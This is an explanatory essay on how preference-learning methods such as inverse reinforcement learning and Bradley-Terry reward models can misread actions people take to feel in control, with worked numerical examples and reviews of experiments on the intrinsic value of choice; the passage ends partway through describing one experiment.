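# Inferring Human Preferences from Actions Taken to Feel in Control

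## Learning preferences from behaviour, and what it means to act to feel in control

Preference learning is any method by which a machine estimates what a person wants from choices, demonstrations, ratings or corrections. Social networks use it to pick which stories to show someone, economists to predict how car buyers would respond to a new tax, and AI developers to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. All of these methods rely on the idea that people tend to choose what they value, so a record of their choices is evidence about their values. This is true often enough to be very useful, but it is less reliable when people act to feel in control, because they also value making their own decisions, knowing for certain how things stand, and finding things much as they left them. A machine that mistakes such an act for a preference about outcomes misjudges what the person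 wants, and an assistant that relies on the mistake can take away what the person cared about.

### From behaviour to a reward function

Most of these methods try to estimate a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the machine learns by trial and error to behave in ways that raise its score. The right function is obvious in chess, but for most tasks nobody knows how to write it down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning instead works out the reward function from behaviour, given a model of how the person turns rewards into actions. Economists independently developed much the same mathematics in the 1980s, while trying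 to forecast how people would react to untried policies.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google engineers estimated travellers' road preferences from about 110 million recorded trips. The map describes each stretch of road by features such as its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type. The method begins with a guess at how much drivers mind each feature. It works out which routes a driver with those dislikes would take, compares them with the routes drivers took, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. After many rounds, every stretch of road has a score for how much drivers mind it, and the app can recommend the route with the lowest total between any two points, including pairs that no recorded trip connected. Handling such pairs is the main reason to learn a reward function, because a program that only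 copied drivers would have little data to work from where no driver had been.

Chatbot developers use a closely related method. A person reads two answers and marks the better one, and a program learns to score answers so that the marked ones would have been the likely choices. This method also uses a formal model of choice, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that learning from observed behaviour and learning from ratings both assume a person who more or less maximises some reward.

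### Why every method needs a model of the person

People turn what they want into what they do through knowledge, foresight, habit and self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. They prove that without some assumption about the planner, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. For example, a woman who drives to work by the ring road may want to arrive early and plan well. She may instead want to arrive late, but always do the opposite of what would achieve that. Or she might want nothing in particular and just take the ring road. All three explanations predict that she will take the same route tomorrow.

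Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones, which are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. So the learner, the machine that does the inferring, has to start from assumptions that it could not get from any amount of observation. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and mostly agree about who is being foolish. Still, what the learner infers depends heavily on the assumptions it starts with.

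In practice, researchers assume a simple model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual models: a person who always takes the best option, a person who takes better options exponentially more often than worse ones but is otherwise random (the Boltzmann-rational model), and a close mathematical variant of the Boltzmann model. In the Boltzmann model, a single number, the rationality parameter (β), sets how reliably the person picks the better option. People are more complicated than any of these models, so the models suffer from misspecification, meaning that they don't match how people actually choose. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly.

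Sometimes even unlimited data of the available kind cannot single out one explanation, a problem called non-identifiability. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Observation to Intervention* for a user whose perception distorts results in a fixed way. This user behaves exactly like someone who sees accurately in a world where the results really are as the first user perceives them, so an observer who watches only actions can never tell the two apart.

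When a model omits something that affects behaviour, the fitting procedure attributes its effect to something the model does include. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives a harmless example. The map wrongly listed a popular road in Nottingham as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes, but drivers used the road anyway. The system could assign a separate value to every stretch of road, and it gave the gated stretch a large bonus. The bonus cancelled the map's error and made the recommendations correct, but it doesn't represent anything drivers want. Attitudes to risk can be misattributed in the same way. If a person weighs rare accidents more heavily than their probability warrants, and the learner assumes they weight outcomes by probability, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) warns that the learned reward may misrepresent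 how the person values the outcomes themselves.

Successful prediction is also a weak safeguard against inferring the wrong preferences. In an essay on learning human values, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

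### Felt control, actual control and the value of choosing

Psychologists use the word "control" to mean many things. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than a hundred terms. One basic distinction was between actual control, the degree to which a person's actions change what happens, and felt control, the person's sense that what happens depends on them, whether or not it does. The encyclopedia article *Control, Perceived* divides felt control into the belief that the outcome is controllable at all and the belief that one has the skill to bring it about.

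People can feel more control than they have, or less. A lottery player who picks "lucky" numbers may feel some control over the draw but has none. A patient who could slow an illness by changing diet may feel helpless and do nothing. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, built the distinction between felt and actual control into their materials. Some participants chose among options that all led to the same result. Others chose among options with different results but did not know which was which, so their choice affected the result but they could not use it to get the one they wanted.

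Choosing has instrumental value when it leads to better outcomes. For example, a diner who orders from the menu is more likely to get a dish she enjoys than one who takes whatever the kitchen sends. *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics* recounts psychologists' proposal that having a choice is also valuable in itself. The control value (d) of a decision is how much making it oneself is worth to a person, beyond the outcome it brings. It can be negative, as when someone is glad to let a friend order for the table. Instrumental value and control value usually occur together in ordinary life, which is much of why it is difficult to infer preferences from choices. A driver who insists on her own route may enjoy choosing, or may know about roadworks that the app has missed.

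### Three kinds of act

Looking back on his influential 1973 review in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983), the psychologist James Averill distinguished three kinds of control: acting directly on one's surroundings, reducing uncertainty and finding meaning in events, and having a choice among courses of action. Similar actions complicate preference learning. People keep decisions for themselves, act to end uncertainty, and act to keep the world as they expect it. A reward function over outcomes can represent where a driver ends up and how long it took her, but it usually omits who chose the road, what she knows, and whether her day went as she expected.

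Choosing one's own route is the plainest example of keeping a decision for oneself. Suppose a driver overrules her navigation app and takes another road, no faster and no prettier, because she likes to find her own way. A learner that records only the features of roads will attribute her choice to the road, perhaps to its trees or its lack of traffic lights. If a self-driving car uses this estimate, it will take that road every morning without asking, and she will no longer get to choose. If she overrules the car in favour of a third road, the learner must either revise the values it assigns to roads again or lower its rationality parameter and treat her as erratic. Lowering the parameter gives less weight to everything she does, including the choices where she cares a great deal about the road. Google's engineers removed trips with loops and unusually long trips before training. That is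 sensible for learning about roads, but it may also discard some trips whose routes drivers chose for reasons unrelated to the road.

The mistake can also stay hidden until the assistant takes over. If a person made every choice in the record, their control never varied, so the record can't show how much they valued it. The learned values may fit the record perfectly and still not account for the control the person loses when the assistant begins to decide. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that restricting choice can reduce a person's sense of autonomy even when the task goes better, so a measure of performance may also miss the loss.

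A man locks his front door, walks to the car, and walks back to try the handle. If he doubts that he turned the key, the check has instrumental value, because he can still lock up. By the third check it has hardly any, and he wants only to stop doubting. He is then close to seeking non-instrumental information, which cannot change any later decision or outcome. The checks take two minutes and leave the door as it was, so the learner can either dismiss them as noise or infer that he values security enough to spend the time. An assistant that made the second inference would overestimate how much he values security and recommend a second lock and an alarm, which would give him two more things to check. A message confirming that the door is locked would suit him better, though it might not end his doubt either.

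People also restore routines to feel in control. After two weeks with builders in her kitchen, a woman goes back to eating breakfast at seven, listening to her usual radio station and keeping the kettle to the left of the stove. She may only want a predictable morning, and another steady routine might suit her equally well once she was used to it. Such acts are close to sensemaking, in which people build an account of an unclear situation that is good enough to act on. The learner observes only the details of her routine, so it infers that she highly values the hour, the station and the position of the kettle. An assistant acting on this estimate turns down an early meeting she would have liked and never plays her anything new. Because she now encounters few alternatives, her later behaviour will seem to confirm the estimate.

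A researcher can count "she chose it herself" as part of the outcome, because a reward can depend on the action as well as on its result. But more explanations then fit the same behaviour. A driver might take a detour because she likes the road, because she likes choosing, or both, and a single detour is not enough to tell how much each reason mattered.

### Error, bias, false belief and unmodelled preference

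When a person's behaviour does not match what the learner expects, the mismatch can have quite different causes.

- Random error is a departure from the person's own best choice that follows no pattern, as when a driver misses a turning.
- Systematic bias is a departure that follows a pattern, as with the smoker in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, who lights up every day while wishing to quit.
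- A false belief leads a person to choose sensibly from a wrong picture of the world, like the customer whom Steinhardt and Evans imagine walking to a café that has already closed.
- An unmodelled preference is something the person really wants and the learner has no way to represent, as when the user of a household robot wants cups carried close to the table and the robot's model has no term for distance from the table.

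The robot comes from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). A person who pushes its arm down is giving a clear instruction, but a robot without the right term will treat the push as evidence for some other goal and act on that. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot check how well any of its hypotheses explains the push, and hold back when none does. They concede that a robot may explain an unmodelled wish tolerably well with the terms it has, and attribute the rest to slight noise. This happens more easily when its set of hypotheses is richer.

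The right response depends on the cause. Random error tends to average out as observations accumulate, so a learner can wait for more data. If the choice is biased, an assistant might help the person resist it. Someone with a false belief mostly needs to be told that the café is closed. If the person has a preference that the model leaves out, the assistant should improve the model and, in the meantime, leave the person's choice alone.

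Actions taken to feel in control fall under more than one of these headings. The driver who enjoys finding her way has an unmodelled preference. The lottery player who thinks that picking the numbers improves the odds has a false belief, and a man who checks his door ten times and wishes he could stop looks more like a case of bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes to correct human ratings for known biases, raises a moral dilemma about what it means to recover someone's true preference when they expressed a different one. It proposes reinterpreting people's choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a reasonable rule for well-documented errors of judgement, but it gives less guidance about the wish to feel in control, where it is unclear whether the person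 has made an error at all.

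## The standard model of noisy choice and four readings of one decision

People sometimes choose an option that looks worse, as when a driver ignores her navigation system. A learner needs a rule for how often to expect this, and most preference learning uses the Boltzmann-rational model. Working through its short formula by hand shows how one record of trips can support four different accounts of what the driver wants.

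### From values to probabilities and back

Suppose each option has a value to the person. The model turns the value into a weight, exp(β × value), where exp is the exponential function. The probability that she picks an option is its share of the total weight:

P(option) = exp(β × its value) / (the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options)

With two options, only the difference between their values matters. If option A is better by D, she picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × D)). When A is half a point better and β is 2, that probability is about 73%. With the same half-point difference, it is more than 99% at β = 10 and 50% at β = 0.

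To learn from behaviour, the machine inverts this calculation. For each candidate reward function, it works out the probability of each observed choice and multiplies these probabilities together to get the likelihood of the data. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each likelihood by the candidate's prior probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

For example, a learner might start with two candidates that it finds equally plausible. One puts road A a point below road B, and the other puts it half a point above. With β at 2, the candidates give road A probabilities of 12% and 73%. If the driver takes road A once, the probability of the second candidate rises from 50% to 86%. It would rise only to 60% with β at 0.5, and would pass 99.99% with β at 10. So β also determines how much the learner concludes from a single trip. At β = 0, every candidate gives each road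 a probability of 50%, so the learner learns nothing no matter how many trips it observes.

### Where the formula came from

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of picking one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If that holds, every item has a fixed weight, and people pick each item with probability proportional to its weight. Writing the weights as exponentials gives the Boltzmann formula. It is hard to check whether people choose this way, because Luce's own characterization of the rule requires data on choices from every possible menu. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that most experiments and surveys cannot collect such data.

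Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same exponential in a different way. They wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes, and they described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average counts matched those of the recorded trips. Many distributions meet this condition, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, to avoid favoring any route more than the averages required. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

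They fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips left out of the fitting, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone. That is a useful improvement, but the model uses the exponential because it assumes as little as possible beyond the data, so its predictive success is weak evidence that drivers depart from their best route at random.

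### The same formula in chatbot training

Chatbot developers use a version for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. A program called a reward model scores two answers, and the probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−(first score − second score))). This is the two-option Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that economists know it as the binary logit.

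*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked two language models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person preferred that answer. Training on this pair raises the second answer's score relative to the first. The comparison alone can't show whether the person preferred the second answer for the correct name or for the cautious advice.

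Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chatbot itself to fit the comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that this method still uses the same choice model, the Bradley-Terry formula, and scores each answer by how much more probable it has become since this training began.

Comparisons reveal only the difference between two options' scores, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If a person enjoys being asked, and enjoys it equally whichever answer she picks, her enjoyment cancels out of the formula and no number of comparisons will uncover it. Choices therefore reveal a wish for control only when one option satisfies it better than another.

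### One driver, four readings

Suppose a driver's own route is worth 9 to her and the navigation system's route is worth 10. Choosing for herself adds 1.5. She feels that she is choosing only when she turns the suggestion down, so the 1.5 goes to her own route alone and brings it to 10.5. Her β is 2. The half-point difference means that she takes her own route 73% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and how large control values are in practice is a question for experiments.)

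The learner sees only which road she takes. One reading is that she is careless: the learner takes the route values of 9 and 10 as known and attributes everything else to error. Any positive β then predicts that she will take the worse route less than half the time, so the closest the learner can get without a negative β is 50%, at β = 0. A β of −1 would reproduce the 73%, but it would describe someone who seeks out the worse option.

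The learner may instead conclude that she likes her route enough that the drive itself is worth 10.5 to her. Or it may conclude that she falsely believes the route is worth 10.5 when it is worth 9, perhaps because she remembers it from before the council put in traffic lights. In the remaining reading, which is the true one, the route is worth 9 and her control value is 1.5.

More trips give stronger evidence against carelessness. If she takes her own route on 7 of 10 trips, the other readings make that record about twice as probable as carelessness does. At 73 of 100 trips, they make it about 59,000 times as probable. This helps only if the learner's hypotheses include the other readings. If it fits only β, it will assign more and more probability to her picking roads at random.

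Taste, false belief and control value fit equally well after any number of trips, because all three put her route half a point ahead when she chooses. So does a mixture of the three, with half a point of each. A learner that starts by finding them equally plausible will still find them equally plausible after ten years of commuting. Yet they lead an assistant to do different things:

| Reading | Predicted share of trips on her own route | What the assistant does | What the driver gets |
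|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 50% | Takes over and drives the system's route | 10 |
| Taste for her route | 73% | Drives her route for her | 9 |
| False belief | 73% | Takes over and drives the system's route | 10 |
| Control value | 73% | Leaves her the choice | 10.5 |

The last column shows the outcomes if control value is the true explanation. The 10.5 applies when she takes her own route. On the other 27% of trips she accepts the suggestion and gets 10, so her average is about 10.4. She does worst with the assistant that copies her most faithfully, because it takes the worse road without giving her the control that made her choose it.

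Leaving her the choice isn't always best, though. If she has a false belief, she will keep taking the worse road and average about 9.3, when the assistant could have given her 10. If she has a taste for her route, she averages 10.4 by choosing and would get 10.5 from an assistant that took her route for her. If the assistant gives equal weight to the three readings that fit, leaving her the choice and taking over with the system's route are both worth exactly 10 on average. The decision depends entirely on which reading the assistant thought more likely at the outset, and her trips cannot help it distinguish between them.

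It could also tell her how the routes compare and then let her choose. If she had a false belief and accepts the correction, she will take her own route only 12% of the time and average 9.9. If she likes the road or likes to choose, the information won't change her choices, and she will still average 10.4. The average across the three readings is 10.2, which is higher than if it took over. The calculation assumes that being told doesn't make her feel less in charge.

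### Fitting β to the person

Many systems leave β at 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether estimating β helps. They simulated people moving through a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour carried a reward. In a calibration stage, the simulated person pursued four rewards that the learner already knew and gave five responses for each. The learner picked the β that made those responses most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five further responses. They measured the result as regret, where 0 means that acting on the inferred reward did as well as acting on the true one, and 1 means that it did no better than moving at random.

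When the simulated people were noisy exactly as the formula describes, fitting β worked almost as well as knowing it. Fitting β also helped with some simulated people whose errors followed a pattern. For one who was short-sighted and cared too much about the most intense moment of a path, regret was 0.37 with β left at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner with a correct model of both biases.

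Fitting β did not help when the simulated person was an optimist who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimist pursuing one reward was often wrong for the same optimist pursuing another. At some high levels of optimism, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally badly. With extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model could match the behaviour almost perfectly but still led to worse inferences than the correct model of the bias.

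Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. To see why, suppose the driver cares only about the drive, so that the values really are 9 and 10, and she takes the worse road once by mistake. A learner with β at 0.5 gives that mistake a probability of 38%. With β at 10, the probability is below 0.01%, so the learner nearly rules out the true values after one mistake. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available. This is sensible for inferring rewards, but an assistant that thinks a person chooses almost at random has little reason to let her choose.

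They also ran a study with seven volunteers, who steered through the grid with slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from their steering. It made little difference when the volunteers compared two finished paths, a task they did almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how well β alone can stand in for ordinary human biases.

The calibration stage needs people who can pursue a reward on request. One could ask the driver to pretend for a week that only travel time matters. If she then takes the faster road nearly every time, her β must be high, and carelessness is a poor explanation of her usual behaviour. Taste, false belief and control value would all remain possible explanations. If she still enjoys making her own choices during the week, the learner will count that enjoyment as noise, the same mistake that brought β down to 0 in the carelessness reading.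 Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than not learning from her at all.

### Which options was she choosing among?

The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over everything the person could have chosen, and the learner often has to guess what that was. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping and misses the cheaper packet beside it, which has more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if the driver had muted her navigation system that morning, the learner could not infer from her trip how she ranks its route against her own.

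Freedman and colleagues simulated five classes of this mistake in small grid worlds with patches of lava. They measured regret as the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so their figures are on a different scale from those of Ghosal and colleagues. Median regret was zero in every class because the mistake was often too small to change what the robot did, but the mean varied widely. It was 0.228 when the robot's list contained all the person's options plus a better one that she didn't have, and 2.059 when the list also left out some of her real options. The worst case with the second kind of list was 24.7.

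The very bad cases occurred when the person picked the least bad of several poor paths, and her pick was the worst path on the robot's list. The robot then concluded that she liked long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. Other mistakes were harmless on average. If the best path was open to the person and also on the robot's list, leaving options out slightly lowered the average reward, and adding extra ones raised it by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers list too many options rather than too few. However, they drew most of their option sets at random, and people seldom overlook options at random. In a test with a more natural oversight, where the person assumed that every path had to end at the goal, regret was 0.666.

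Adding options creates another problem, which comes from Luce's rule about odds. Suppose the navigation system starts to offer a second version of its route that differs by one side street and is also worth 10. The formula now predicts that the driver will take her own route 58% of the time, down from 73%. But if she is choosing between her way and the system's way, the near-copy shouldn't affect her choice, and she will still take her own route 73% of the time. To fit this, the learner has to raise its estimate of her route's value from 10.5 to about 10.85, even though only the list of options has changed.

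The driver's own list also lacked a ride along her road with the system in charge. That option would distinguish a taste for the road from a wish to choose, because she would value it at 10.5 if she likes the road and at 9 if she likes choosing.

### What developers have kept and what they have changed

The standard model is still the default in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Bradley-Terry the standard framework for learning from paired comparisons. It says the framework assumes that preferences are never circular, that a single number captures them, that only the difference between two numbers matters, and that each comparison is independent of the others, whoever makes it. It also says that people often violate these assumptions.

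*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends the model to people who are still finding out what they like. The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula from her current estimate of each option's value, and her estimates approach the true values over time. This would describe a driver whose false belief fades as she gets to know both roads. Her share of trips on her own route would fall from 73% towards 12%. If she instead liked the road or wanted to choose for herself, the share would stay at 73%. So a long record with a steady share could be evidence against false belief after all, if the learner can assume that she notices how her trips go.

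Much of the new work changes β. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each rater a separate β, so that careful raters count for more. But reliability may not be a fixed trait of the rater. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found in two sets of ratings that people's demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted their inconsistency, which depended more on the combination of person and subject. That favours the approach in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), which lets β vary with the context and learns it together with the reward.

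*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets a separate β for each comparison. A language model estimates how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a known bias, and the method lowers β when the estimate is high. The researchers tested it on simulated ratings in which the biased answer won three times out of four. A chatbot trained this way gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, against about 1.7% with a fixed β and 42.4% before training. The gains depended on how well the language model recognised each bias. For four biases it did little better than chance, and the improvement was at most one percentage point.

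These results are impressive for questions with a correct answer, but the driver's case is harder. The system's route is better, and a judge with that information might well mark every trip on her own route as biased. The learner would then discount the 73 trips where she chose for herself and learn mainly from the 27 where she accepted the suggestion.

Other researchers have changed the formula. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) does not assume a particular curve linking the difference in reward to the probability of a choice. Some methods in Liu and colleagues' survey replace the single reward with the probability that people prefer one answer to another. These methods can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to people attending to different qualities in different comparisons.

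A more basic doubt is whether a settled preference lies behind each choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites experiments in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the faces. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made. If ratings of chatbot answers are similar, a learner that fits them closely may still be fitting something that the way of asking helped to create.

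Pooling many people's choices could also easily obscure a wish for control. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that when people differ, the standard method can get the average preference backwards. Suppose 70% of passengers prefer being driven to choosing the route themselves, by one point, and the other 30% prefer choosing, by four points. On average, passengers are half a point better off choosing. But the formula assumes that people with a strong preference follow it only a little more reliably than people with a mild one, so about 52% of the pooled choices favour being driven. A company that fitted one reward function to everybody would conclude that its passengers would rather not choose. The result can also depend on which other options are available. In simulations for *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), adding a third answer made standard training reverse its choice between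 the first two.

Asking people to choose among three options may help. Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that people's choices of the best of three options can reveal which tastes go together in a population, which comparisons of two options cannot. A car company could let passengers choose the road themselves, be driven along the system's road, or be driven along their own usual road. Enough of these choices could show whether the people who dislike the system's road also dislike being driven along their usual one.

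## Paying to keep a choice: what experiments find

The driver's control value of 1.5 was invented. Economists and psychologists try to measure real control values by letting people choose between making a decision themselves and earning less on average, or letting someone else make it and earning more. But people have sensible reasons to keep decisions even when they take no pleasure in making them. They may think they will choose better, or doubt that the other party will try very hard. The earnings they give up measure control value only if the experimenter has removed these reasons or can subtract their effect. Experiments differ a good deal in how well they do this, and the most careful one gives the smallest estimate.

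### Allowing for overconfidence

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. They also asked people what they thought their chances were, and worked out how often people would bet on themselves if they wanted only to win. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports that this figure was 56.4%, but that people bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, which cost them 8% to 15% of their expected earnings.

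Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran an experiment with 50 people in London. On each trial, a person saw two coloured shapes and tried to pick the better one. In half the experiment the better shape won £10, and in the other half it avoided a loss of £10. No rule connected the shapes to the results, so everybody was right half the time whatever they did. After 120 practice rounds, people could hand each choice to a computer adviser, whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. On half the trials, the adviser was a better deal than choosing for oneself.

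Someone who cared only about money would have delegated half the time, but people delegated on about 29% of trials. They kept the choice 47% of the time when the adviser was the better deal, and gave it away only 5% of the time when the adviser was the worse deal. In the half with winnings, an adviser had to be worth £8.15 for people to be as likely to delegate as to choose for themselves. Their own choices were worth £5, so the premium for keeping the choice was £3.15. In the half with losses, it was £4.18.

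Overconfidence explains some of the premium, but at most about a fifth. People guessed they picked the right shape 57% of the time, when the true rate was 50%. Correcting for this lowers the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. People also judged quite accurately how well they had delegated, which suggests they knew they were losing money.

However, the correction relies on a single guess that people made at the end about their average accuracy. They saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate, so someone who thinks she is right 57% of the time overall may feel almost certain about one particular pair and keep that choice because she expects to earn more by making it herself. She may also doubt the adviser's advertised success rate. The £2.50, half of what a choice was worth, is therefore better read as an upper limit on the value of control than as an estimate of it.

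### The price of authority

An experimenter can avoid asking about beliefs by finding the point at which a person is just willing to give up control. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013; final version 2014) did this with a business game. One player, the principal, could run a project herself or leave it to another player, the agent. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, one better for the principal and one better for the agent, and paid for effort, which set the chance of success. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the project.

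In one round, success paid the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under the agent's, and failure paid 100. If she cares only about her average winnings, her best plan when she keeps control is to buy a 60% chance of success for 36 points, which leaves her with 136 on average. Letting the agent take over gives her the same 136 if his effort produces a 40% chance of success, because he pays for that effort. If she insists on at least a 50% chance before letting him take over, she turns down offers worth up to 145 points to keep 136, so her control value is the difference of 9 points.

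That calculation assumes she doesn't mind risk and doesn't care what the agent earns. To avoid assuming this, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's decisions into two lotteries. One was the gamble she faced by keeping control, and the other was the one she would have faced by handing the decision to the agent at exactly her limit. Later in the session they showed her both lotteries, without mentioning the game, and asked for the smallest sure payment she would take in place of each. Her attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings affect both payments. If deciding had no value of its own, the two payments would be equal.

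On average, the 69 principals put a 16.7% higher price on the lotteries they got by giving up the decision than on those they got by keeping it. The control value was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%. It roughly doubled when the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, so it is closer to a percentage of the stakes than to a fixed amount. It was also larger when the two players' interests agreed than when they conflicted. People have more to lose by giving up a decision when interests conflict, but that loss is instrumental value, which this method takes out.

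An earlier version of the game, from Herz's doctoral thesis, gave 14.2% with 36 principals. Buffat and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and extended it to teams. FORRT's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, a page in an online catalogue of replications, lists their attempt as successful and quotes them as confirming the results for individuals "with remarkable accuracy". The finding is therefore well supported, but it concerns several things at once. The principal who keeps control sets her own effort, decides for another person as well as herself, and avoids depending on a stranger, and few everyday choices involve all three.

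### Choosing between pictures

Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, used an even simpler task. On each trial, a person picked either a free option, which let her choose between two abstract pictures, or a forced option, which made her select a picture the computer had marked. Each picture paid out with a fixed probability, which she had learned during training. The best picture in the free option paid out exactly as often as the forced one.

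The 58 participants took the free option 64% of the time. They took it about as often when the forced picture always paid and the free option contained one picture that always paid and one that never did. Choosing could only reduce their winnings in that case, and they won on 98.9% of free trials compared with 100% of forced ones. Curiosity is a poor explanation, because people had already learned what each picture paid and kept picking the same one.

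To measure the strength of the preference, Munuera and colleagues raised the forced option's reward rate for a new group of 36 people. The best free picture always gave a reward 75% of the time. When the forced picture matched that rate, people took the free option on 68% of trials. This fell to 49% when the forced picture gave a reward 85% of the time and to 39% at 95%. Munuera and colleagues estimated that people would have been indifferent if the forced picture had given a reward 88% of the time, 17% more often than the best free picture. Even at 95%, 32 of the 36 people still sometimes took the free option. People also judged the pictures' odds fairly accurately, and no less accurately for the free pictures than for the forced one, so overestimating the free pictures' odds doesn't explain the preference.

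In a further experiment, the computer sometimes swapped the picture a person had selected for the other one. Swapping 30% of selections lowered the preference for the free option by only about five points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. All the pictures paid equally often, so nobody could gain by choosing one over another. People still reacted to wins and losses when their selection had gone through, but after a swap they mostly repeated their earlier selection, whether or not it had paid. Munuera and colleagues suggest that they did this to hold on to control when something had interfered with it. A learner that saw only the repeated selections could easily mistake them for a liking for one picture.

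People may also want their options to differ from one another, since two buttons that do the same thing offer no real choice. In a pretend casino, 24 students chose between rooms that each had two slot machines paying out coloured tokens. In some rooms both machines gave the same mix of colours, and in others the mixes differed. The students preferred rooms where the mixes differed, even when the average winnings were equal. With another 24 students, the preference vanished when a computer alternated between the machines for them, so a wish for more varied colours does not explain it alone.

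This is weaker evidence for control value than it looks, because variety had instrumental value. The tokens changed in value from time to time, always after a student had committed to a room, and a student with two different machines could then switch to the one that gave the newly valuable colour. The winnings were also imaginary. But the result suggests that a learner should not predict that people will pay much for choices that don't affect the outcome.

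### Pricing a choice between equally good options

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, control for instrumental value most directly. They find two options that a person likes equally, then ask what she would pay to choose between them herself rather than let someone else choose. If she really is indifferent, the other person can't make a worse choice for her, so confidence in her own judgment or distrust of that person gives her no reason to pay.

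To find the two options, the experimenters gave each participant ten choices between lotteries. Lottery A always paid 1,600 points with a probability of 75% and 600 otherwise, or 1,350 on average. Lottery B paid 600 points or a larger prize with equal probability, and the prize varied between 1,890 and 2,840. If a person takes B when the prize is 2,300 and A when it is 2,200, she must be indifferent at some prize in between. A computer program chose each new prize to make her answer as informative as possible. It used the same Boltzmann formula as most preference learning, and it estimated her consistency (its version of β) along with her indifference point. Consistency matters because an inconsistent person's indifference point can only be estimated roughly, so she might still prefer one of the options and have a reason to want the choice.

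Participants then made ten more decisions about their own two equally good lotteries. Each time, they could choose a lottery themselves at a stated price or leave the choice to an anonymous participant, who earned the same whichever he picked. The price ran from 600 points down to minus 600, with a negative price being a bonus for choosing. Freundt and colleagues write the value of keeping the choice as the value of lottery A, plus the person's control value, d, minus the price. The value of delegating is the value of lottery A. The two are equal when the price equals d, so the price at which a person switches between choosing and delegating is her control value.

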